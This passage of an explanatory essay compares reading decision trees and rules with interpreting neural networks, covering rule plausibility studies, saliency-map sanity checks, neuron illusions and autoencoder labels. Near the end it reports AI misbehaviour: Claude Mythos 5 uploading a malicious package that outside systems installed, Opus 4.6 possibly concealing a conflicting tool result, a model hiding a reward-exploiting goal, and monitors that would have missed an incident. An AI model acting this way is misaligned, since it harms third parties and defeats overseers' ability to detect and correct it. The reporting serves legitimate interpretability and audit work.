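Naming a concept is a harder case. Spelling out a combination of three conditions twice takes six terms. Defining it once under a name and using the name twice also takes six: three for the conditions, one for the name in the definition and two for its uses. If the combination appears ten times, spelling it out takes 30 terms and naming it takes 14, so names greatly reduce description length for anything that recurs often. In the experiment with aliens, each name appeared only twice in the rules, so the two versions were probably similar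 in length, but people took 8 to 13 seconds longer with the names. The experiment doesn't show how many uses it takes before a name saves the reader time as well as space.

A short description can also leave the reader with too much to work out. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine which of Shapiro's 209,718 positions White can win, but a person would have to search through long sequences of moves to get the answers. Shapiro's nine trees add nothing that the rules don't already imply, but they are useful because they spare the reader this search. Ai and colleagues tried to measure this kind of work in their noughts-and-crosses experiment by estimating how many symbols a person has to process, not just how long the rules are.

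Gauderis and colleagues recognise that the standard measure of complexity models people poorly because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. They mention an alternative called epiplexity, which assumes that this power is limited. Researchers would still have to set the limit by testing people, and it would differ between readers.

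## Does a convincing explanation describe what the model does?

An explanation can be short, easy to follow and wrong. Suppose a lender says, "We approve people with savings because savers repay their loans." Anyone can read the rules of the lender's model to check whether it approves people with savings, but checking whether savers repay their loans requires records of who repaid.

A path through a decision tree lists the tests that led to a prediction, so anyone who copies it correctly has described how the tree made that prediction. With trees and rules, people instead risked taking a plausible rule as a fact about the world, as the Colorado judge did with District N. Faithfulness to the model became a separate problem when researchers began to extract trees from neural networks, because people were then reading one model to learn about another.

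### Which rules people find convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five experiments on plausibility and collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people on an online work platform. Participants saw pairs of rules that a program had learned about traffic deaths, the quality of living in cities, films or mushrooms. The researchers chose topics that people could understand without training but couldn't judge from expert knowledge.

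In the first experiment, people said which rule in each pair was more plausible. One rule was longer, but both covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while the long rule did so if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

| Topic | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation between extra length and preference |
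|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic deaths | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

A positive correlation means that people tended to favour the longer rule. Only the results for cities and mushrooms were statistically significant, and people did not significantly prefer shorter rules on any topic. The strongest result, for mushrooms, comes from only ten pairs, so something else about those rules may have contributed.

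One possible cause is the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated with an imaginary woman called Linda. She is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. In their study, 85 per cent of people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. But

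P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller)

because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 in 100 women like Linda work as bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people were judging how closely each description resembled Linda, and the extra detail improved the resemblance. Extra conditions may make a rule about mushrooms more convincing in the same way.

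The comparison isn't exact, because adding a condition to a rule narrows the cases it covers, and the rule may be more accurate on those that remain. A rule that is right for 60 per cent of mushrooms with white gills might be right for 90 per cent of those that also have a ring. So preferring a longer rule isn't always a logical mistake. In most of these pairs, though, the two rules were about equally accurate, so the data gave no reason to prefer the longer one.

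Some people may also have misread the word "and". In "She invited friends and colleagues", each guest could be either one, and someone who reads a rule this way will think that extra conditions make it cover more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with people who had first passed questions on the logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, with a correlation of 0.28. But 31 per cent failed the new entry quiz for cities and 44 per cent failed the one for mushrooms, compared with 11 and 13 per cent before, so the people who passed may have differed from the original group in other ways.

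In another experiment, the researchers told people how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. People favoured rules with a higher percentage but ignored the number of films. For example, one rule was right about 518 of 995 films, or 52 per cent, and another about 29 of 55, or 53 per cent. With only 55 films, chance could easily shift the result by 7 percentage points, so the second rule's slightly higher percentage is not evidence that it is better.

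People may also want more from a rule than a correct prediction. "It has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant, but it leaves out that elephants are large and grey and have tusks. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight for every attribute. So when software removes unneeded tests from a tree's path, the resulting reason is more exact, but some readers will find it less convincing.

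### Rules that match what experts expect

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, used a rule learner to detect early dementia from people's answers to memory tests, along with their age, sex and education. One of the decision lists it learned began with this rule:

- If the patient has more than five years of education, doesn't know the date and doesn't know the name of a nearby street, predict "normal".

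Neurologists regard not knowing the date as a sign of impairment, so the rule made little sense to them. The researchers then stopped the program from using wrong answers as signs of health or right answers as signs of illness. Over 50 trials, its average accuracy was 90.7 per cent with this restriction and 90.6 per cent without it. When they reversed the restriction, so that the program could use these answers only in ways that contradicted medical opinion, accuracy fell to 88.1 per cent.

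In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), Pazzani and colleagues asked medical experts how willing they would be to use machine-learned rules in practice. On average, the experts were more willing to use the rules learned under the restriction, which were at least as accurate as the others.

Rule learners produce odd conditions partly because they run short of data. A program selects each new condition using only the cases that meet the earlier ones, so it may select the last condition from a handful of patients, among whom coincidences are common. Several conditions may also work equally well, and the program's selection criterion doesn't favor the one that makes sense to a neurologist. Rudin therefore argues for letting an expert choose among many good models.

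Here the rules that experts preferred were no less accurate. But experts will also tend to reject a rule that is surprising and correct. Pazzani and colleagues acknowledge that rules violating expectations might lead to new insights if researchers tried to explain them.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients with a low risk of dying, whom doctors could treat at home. One program learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern was real in the data, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that patients with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A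 hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

Testing the rule on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes one of the project's data sets, which covers 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. All of them had been in hospital, so the data could not show what happens to people with asthma who stay at home. Doctors recognised the problem because they could read the rule and it contradicted what they knew.

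The project's most accurate models were neural networks, and the researchers were sure these had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs. But they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned, so they chose a simpler model whose weights they could read and change.

The rules missed some patterns in the data. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate readable model, which graphs the risk for each input and adds up the results. It showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients too had received earlier and more aggressive care. In a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana said that the networks of the 1990s had probably learned similar patterns about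 chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. People can therefore use a readable model to find a problem in an unreadable one only if both have learned the same pattern.

If doctors had added a restriction like the one in the dementia study in advance, so that asthma couldn't lower the predicted risk, the program would not have produced the asthma rule, and nobody would have had a reason to ask how hospitals treated patients with asthma. It is safer to train the program without restrictions first, have experts investigate whatever surprises them, and add restrictions afterwards.

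Plausible patterns need the same scrutiny, but people are less likely to give it. In the newer model, risk rises slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity, insurance or willingness to seek care, but they can't rule out an accident of the data. They stress that although the model shows accurately how it makes its predictions, it still shows only correlations. Testing directly whether a pattern is causal would mean changing patients' treatment and comparing the results, which is often unethical.

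### Trees that stand in for networks

The pneumonia researchers guessed what their networks had learned from a separate set of rules. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, developed a more direct method. His program, Trepan, grows a decision tree by asking a trained network questions:

1. It starts with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. It picks the leaf where another test is likely to bring the tree closest to the network.
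3. It gathers the training cases that reach this leaf. If there are too few, it invents more inputs that would follow the same path.
4. It asks the network to classify these cases and chooses the test that best separates the network's answers. A test can have the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".
5. It repeats the process until the tree reaches a size limit or further tests are no longer worthwhile.

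Trepan can invent cases, so it doesn't run short of data in the lower parts of the tree, unlike the dementia program, which ran short towards the end of its rules. Craven judged the trees by their size, accuracy and fidelity to the network. Where networks predicted better than ordinary decision trees, Trepan's trees did too, and they were about as complex as the ordinary ones. Someone who only wants an accurate, readable predictor can use such a tree without caring how the network works.

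As with the imitation of COMPAS, high fidelity doesn't show that the tree and the network use the same information. Suppose a network predicts a low risk for exactly those pneumonia patients who have asthma, and its stand-in does so for exactly those who carry an inhaler. Among 1,000 patients, 950 have both or neither. Then

fidelity = 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95 per cent

but for the other 50 patients, the two models disagree every time. The 95 per cent measures only how often asthma and inhalers go together. If the hospital gave every patient an inhaler, the stand-in would predict a low risk for everyone, while the network's predictions would stay the same.

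The remedy is to test patients who have asthma or an inhaler but not both, which a program can invent. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have asthma and 10 per cent carry an inhaler. If the program assigns the two independently, 18 per cent of its invented patients will have exactly one of them. A tree that uses inhalers will then match the network only 82 per cent of the time, while a tree that uses asthma will always match it. But some invented patients may be unlike any real person, and the network's predictions for them may not matter.

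Even a tree that identifies the right inputs doesn't describe the steps the network takes from input to output. To check those steps, researchers have to change something inside the network, for example by suppressing features in a traced circuit.

### Heat maps that don't depend on the network

A saliency map colours the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. The simplest kind calculates

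E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the picture and S is the network's score for a class, such as "bird". Each value shows how much the score would change if one pixel changed slightly. A variant called Guided Backprop works backwards through the network in the same way but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the saliency maps. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains how it recognises a bird should change. The plain gradient maps changed, but those from Guided Backprop and a related method stayed almost the same, even when every weight was random.

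In a second test, the researchers trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95 per cent of the labels. These networks had not learned what handwritten zeros look like in general, yet Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit, as a person would expect.

Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using a classifier. People expect a classifier to rely on the bird in a photo, so a map that traces the bird's outline seems right. Another popular method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have a value of 0, so they stay blank whatever the network computes, and the digit stands out in every map.

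A large change in the maps under the random-weight test does not establish that they show what the model uses to classify an image, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A map made of random noise also changes completely each time, so it gets an excellent score even though it explains nothing. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and takes the large change in the maps as a sign that they show what the model uses.

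Failing the random-weight test isn't conclusive either. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are trained or random. A correct map will leave the lake blank in both cases, so it will look partly unchanged. Binder and colleagues also covered up parts of pictures to see whether the regions a map marked as important affected the prediction, and Guided Backprop did better than plain gradients. They recommend against judging a method by the random-weight test alone. Covering up parts of a picture also has a weakness, because it produces pictures unlike those the network learned from.

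### The BERT neuron that changed its meaning

Hendrycks and Hiscott's example of a misread neuron comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). The researchers searched several collections of text for the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly. Among Quora questions, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

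To see how common this was, the researchers picked 25 neurons at random and took the ten sentences in a collection that most activated each neuron. Two people looked for a pattern in each group, and in groups of ten random sentences, without knowing which groups were random. Both found a pattern for 80 per cent of the neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the random groups. Across four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

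They also tried random directions, which mix the activity of all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. Both readers found a pattern in 82 per cent of these. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the neuron to represent that pattern.

This probably happens because BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space of possible activity. The strongest examples in any direction will then often be a cluster of related sentences. Similarly, the northernmost streets may be the harbour in one town and the university in another, but "north" doesn't mean "harbour" or "university".

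Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing an interpretation on several collections of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly follows this advice by drawing each neuron's examples from at least two sources. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest examples all came from one kind of text. Critics have raised the same concern about Goodfire's neuron descriptions.

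### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weight idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another AI model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage had activated that feature.

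In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model a new random code each time a word appeared, so that nothing identified the word. The descriptions then scored little better than guessing.

The good scores for random networks may be accurate. A network with random weights still responds in a recognisable way to the word "Tuesday", so an autoencoder can learn a feature for it, and "fires on Tuesday" may be a perfect description of that feature. But the description gives no information about what the network learned in training. The scores also didn't reflect that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models still responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring this range and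 routinely including a random network for comparison.

This problem is less likely to affect a test like the one Goodfire's researchers used for neurons, which checks whether descriptions can repair a damaged model's predictions. A random network makes no useful predictions to repair.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction. Features from the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of their descriptions, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without disturbing others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal ones. Chanin's audit had found part of RAVEL reliable, but a test can give consistent results without showing whether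 the model uses the features being tested.

The restricted autoencoders still had considerable freedom, because "close" allowed an arrow to turn by about 37 degrees, enough to give an arrow of length 1 a component of 0.6 in a newly learned direction. When the researchers fixed the arrows completely, the RAVEL score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 for normal training at similar levels of sparsity. Learning the directions therefore helped, but random directions were enough to get most of the score. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

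They also tested autoencoders on data they had built from 3,200 artificial features compressed into 100 numbers, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the features the autoencoders found were among the most common. An autoencoder could therefore have good reconstruction and convincing labels but lack a rare feature that someone is looking for, such as one for deception.

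## Where the comparison between rules and neural circuits fails

Experience with trees and rules can make people too pessimistic about interpreting neural networks, because some of the faults of trees don't occur in networks. It can also make them too optimistic when people reading trees had help that isn't available for networks.

### Units

When a tree tests "savings", the reader knows where the information is and what it means. In a network, researchers have to find out both. Williams and colleagues call the internal activity that carries the information a feature's "vehicle", and the property this activity represents the feature's "content".

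It is easy to mislabel what a neuron detects. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A researcher who saw a neuron respond to such photographs might well label it "fish". If a decision tree used a column called "fingers visible", its reliance on fingers would be obvious, but only because somebody chose and named the columns. A tree grown on raw pixels might test whether pixel 4,071 is brighter than 0.6, which is no easier to interpret than a neuron.

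Networks also use methods that nobody thought to look for. One small transformer learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. It used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, rather than carrying as a person might. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

The parts can even depend on chance. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes how a sparse autoencoder retrained from a different random start may learn different features that cover the same range of activity. Suppose a model's activity at some point is the pair of numbers (3, 1). One autoencoder might have a feature for each number, with strengths 3 and 1. Another might have features for the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), with strengths 2 and 1. Both rebuild (3, 1) exactly, but they give the reader different features to label. Breiman's trees also changed when he removed a little of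 the data, but each new tree still tested inputs with familiar names.

Cammarata avoids this problem by studying neurons, which are fixed once the network is trained. He still has to describe what they do, and his tools sometimes produce wrong descriptions. One neuron in a language model responded to the Titanic, and a tool indicated that it also responded to unrelated things. The tool used only the text before each word, but in many of the cases that seemed unrelated, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

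On this point the record is too hopeful. People who struggled with trees usually started from parts that already had names.

### Completeness

The text of a tree is the whole model, so a reader can use it to check whether a claim holds in every possible case. For example, the lender's five-leaf tree never approves someone who has an unpaid debt and no savings, because two of its three approving leaves require savings and the third requires that the applicant have no unpaid debt. Software can check such claims exactly for much larger trees.

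A network's weights are the whole model, just as a rule set is, but nobody can read them. Researchers need a second, readable description, which is usually an approximation. Attribution graphs, for instance, need error terms for whatever their features miss. Researchers can't make up for these gaps by trying every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens.

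Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. A careful reader can predict a small tree's output for any input. For a large language model, only the practical goals are currently realistic.

The record of decision trees and rule sets also makes interpreting neural networks look easier than it is. Random forests and MYCIN's rules were complete descriptions of what those programs did, and people still didn't understand them well. Researchers who study neural networks face similar difficulties with incomplete descriptions.

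### Reuse

Suppose a model has to decide whether ten bits, each 0 or 1, contain an odd number of ones. This function is called parity. A decision tree for parity has to test every bit on every path. If a path skipped one, flipping that bit would change the right answer but not the tree's. *Separating Circuits* (2021) gives the general result, that a tree for the parity of n bits needs a depth of n. Each test doubles the number of paths, so

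leaves = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

*Spectral Norm of Symmetric Functions* (2012) points out that a complete tree that tests every bit can compute any function, so no function of ten bits needs a bigger tree than this. A rule set is hardly better, since it needs 512 rules with ten conditions each, one for every combination with an odd number of ones.

A circuit can do the same job with nine XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first gate takes bits 1 and 2. The next takes the first gate's output and bit 3, and so on. For the bits

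1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0

the nine gates output

1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

The last output is 1, which is correct because the input has five ones. Each gate outputs 1 when the number of ones so far is odd, so anyone who understands one gate understands all nine. The circuit is still small if XOR isn't available as a single gate. *Lower Bounds for the Size of Nondeterministic Circuits* (2015) shows that parity takes 3(n − 1) simpler gates, which is 27 for ten bits.

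The tree is so large because its branches can't rejoin. After two tests, a case that began 0, 0 and one that began 1, 1 both have an even number of ones so far, but the tree needs a separate copy of all the remaining tests for each. If branches could rejoin, 19 tests would be enough, one for the first bit and two for each of the other nine. *On the parity complexity measures of Boolean functions* (2010) studies a more drastic change, in which a single test can compute the parity of any group of bits. Such a tree needs one test and two leaves.

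Trees were therefore hard to read partly because of their format, rather than what they computed. Shapiro had already made the format more flexible by nesting named trees. Networks may reuse parts much more widely. According to Sharkey and colleagues, deep learning rests on the hypothesis that networks generalise because many cases share the same computation. If so, a network has one part where a tree might need hundreds of copies, and the difficulty of reading trees overstates how hard networks are to interpret.

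Reuse has limits, though. A chain of nine gates needs nine steps, and networks have a fixed number of layers. *Separating Circuits* gives a lower bound for circuits that have d layers and use only AND, OR and NOT. For large n, such a circuit for parity needs at least

2^(0.1 × n^(1/(d − 1)))

gates, which grows very quickly when d is small. Neurons can do more than these gates. Ten neurons in a single layer are enough for ten bits if the first switches on when there is at least one 1, the second when there are at least two, and so on. The output is then

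n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ + … − n₁₀

Five ones give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 0. This network is as easy to read as the chain, but it counts the ones instead of keeping a running answer. A researcher who knows that a network computes parity compactly still doesn't know which method it uses.

Shared parts are also harder to change safely, because an edit that corrects one behaviour may break others. Reversing the answer at one leaf of the tree changes the result for only one of the 1,024 inputs, while reversing the output of the first XOR gate changes it for all of them.

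### Scale

Shapiro judged single trees of about 96 nodes much harder to understand than his nine small trees, and Gaines found even the small ones fairly hard. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, over 300,000 times the number of nodes in one of those single trees. Readers could not understand the network if they had to go through these features one at a time.

Readers wouldn't have to read every feature if the features formed meaningful groups. Suppose every ten features formed a group with its own description, every ten groups formed a larger group, and so on. After seven levels, 30 million features would be reduced to three groups. Someone looking for the source of one behaviour could read those three descriptions, then ten more at each of the seven levels below, 73 in all. But a description that is wrong about some of its group could lead the reader to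 the wrong branch. Shapiro's chess expert supplied reliable groups, but nobody has done so for a language model.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, which describes a model's state in prose without listing its parts. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives the list of numbers that make up the model's activity at one point and writes a few paragraphs about it, in fewer than 500 tokens. The second is trained to reconstruct the numbers from those paragraphs alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error, as it does for a sparse autoencoder. The trained versions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activity, so a reader of the text misses the rest.

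This training goal doesn't reward text for being true, or even readable. To keep the text in ordinary language, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another AI model. In some early runs without this step, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

Size may be less of an obstacle to explaining one behaviour of a network than it was to interpreting trees, because a higher-level description can leave out most of the network's parts. It is a greater obstacle than it was for trees when the claim is about the whole network.

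### Reader

The experiments with trees and rules overstate the labour needed to interpret a neural network, because people did the reading in those experiments and AI systems can now describe and test the parts of a network in bulk. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that an automated process described and scored 540 features of a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, for about $50. At that rate, about nine cents a feature, 30 million features would cost about $2.8 million, which a large AI company could afford.

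It is harder to say how accurate the labels are. A common test, like the one Heap and colleagues used, asks an AI scorer whether the words marked in a passage fit a feature's description. Half the result depends on passages that activate the feature and half on passages that don't:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

In stored tests of 500 features from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, AI scorers reached 0.838, where guessing gives 0.5. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a rule that never looks at a feature's description can score higher.

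The rule counts the marked words in a passage. Suppose a feature responds to four words in a typical active passage, but only two of these responses reach 30 per cent of the strongest one. The software marks those two words. An inactive passage has no responses, so the software marks as many words as the feature responds to in an average active passage, which is four. The rule "accept unless there are four marks" is then nearly always right. In the real data, inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9. When Chen gave the rule the number of marks on inactive passages, it scored 0.969. A version that inferred this number from the marks scored 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the AI scorers.

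Chen did not find that the AI scorers were counting marks, and when he retested one of them without the clue, its score stayed about the same. But a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a description if a rule can score higher without using it. Published comparisons between sets of features may still be right, because the clue could raise every set's score by a similar amount.

A cleaner test suggests that the labels contain real but limited information. Chen took passages cut at random places and had an AI model predict from a feature's label how strongly each word would activate the feature. Across 49 features, the average correlation with the true activity was 0.331. A correlation of that size corresponds to about 11 per cent of the variation. When he shuffled the labels among the features, the average correlation fell to 0.013. These features come from an old, small model, and labels for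 features in newer models may be better.

The paragraphs that natural language autoencoders produce contain many false details. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby words. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined.

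An AI investigator can still benefit from such imperfect text. The researchers had AI agents audit the model that Marks and colleagues had built with a hidden goal. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover that the model was exploiting known flaws in its reward system, even without access to its training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The natural language autoencoder had started as a copy of the audited model, so it may have been revealing knowledge that the copy already had.

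A person can understand something about a network that only an AI has read, if the AI's explanation lets them predict the network's behavior themselves. Suppose an AI reports that a model refuses certain requests because it misclassifies questions about cleaning products as questions about poisons. A person can then predict that the model will refuse a harmless question about bleach, and test this. If several such predictions come true, the person has understood something about the model. If they have to go back to the AI for every new prediction, they are trusting its answers without understanding them, as people already did with the original model.

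Michie's ultra-strong standard would show whether people had learned anything from the AI's report. None of the label scores above uses that standard, because an AI does both the reading and the answering.

Checking a sample of the labels can leave important mistakes undetected. If a person checks 300 labels chosen at random and finds no mistakes, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the labels are wrong. But 1 per cent of 30 million labels is 300,000, and the label for a feature that matters for safety could be among them. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, and a large collection of fluent labels could easily lead to it.

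### Purpose

MYCIN's printed rules disappointed GUIDON's students, who wanted to learn medicine. The same rules would have been more useful to someone investigating a mistake by MYCIN, because they correctly described what the program had done. A safety investigator often needs this kind of description too, and may need it for only one mechanism behind one behaviour.

In Anthropic's 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five such conversations with a natural language autoencoder. In each, the explanations repeatedly referred to the language of the coming answer well before the model began writing it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to have inferred that the user was a native speaker of that language. In the Russian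 case, the user had mentioned vodka, but references to Russian appeared before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

This pattern made the researchers suspect that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. Such examples would have taught the model to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found examples like this.

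They used the internal evidence to decide where to look. Because anyone could read the faulty examples, they didn't have to rely on the explanations being right. They also didn't need to know how the network recognised a Russian speaker or which neurons took part.

In another case from the same audit, the researchers needed to know more about the mechanism. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like an attempt to deceive the user. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. They referred to deception only at the point where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead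 anyone.

An attribution graph supported the account of the calculation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's result. The graph doesn't show whether the model meant to mislead. The conclusion that it did rests mainly on when the explanations mentioned deception, and such explanations are often wrong about details.

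Anthropic's September 2026 alignment assessment of four cybersecurity incidents shows how much harder questions about belief can be. It examined an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake connected it to the real internet. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept calling its surroundings a simulation, and Anthropic wanted to know whether it believed this.

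In 234 actions, the model explicitly described its surroundings as simulated. For 44 of them, about 19 per cent, a natural language autoencoder produced text suggesting that the surroundings were real. Another tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar sentences. The investigators considered these results inconclusive by themselves. They saw the same difficulty when the autoencoder described some of the model's later answers as "building a justification for continuing". The description could reveal a hidden motive or just reflect an answer that argued for carrying on.

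The investigators learned more from experiments on the model's behaviour. They showed the results of its actions one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions, so its earlier commitments had evidently affected its judgement. The investigators said they trusted written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

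Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026), the report published with the model, had sounded more confident. It said that when the model acts recklessly for a user, interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive." That statement concerns different tests, so the two documents don't conflict, but both depend on inferring what a model knows from its internal activity.

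The investigators could check their explanation of the Russian answers against the training data, but they had no comparable record of what Mythos 5 believed. Generalizing from the history of rules would therefore make us too pessimistic about investigations whose findings can be confirmed in some other way. When they can't be, an investigator has the same reason as a reader of rules to distrust an explanation that merely sounds right.

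AI readers can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents but missed this one, because they would have concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that its environment was simulated.
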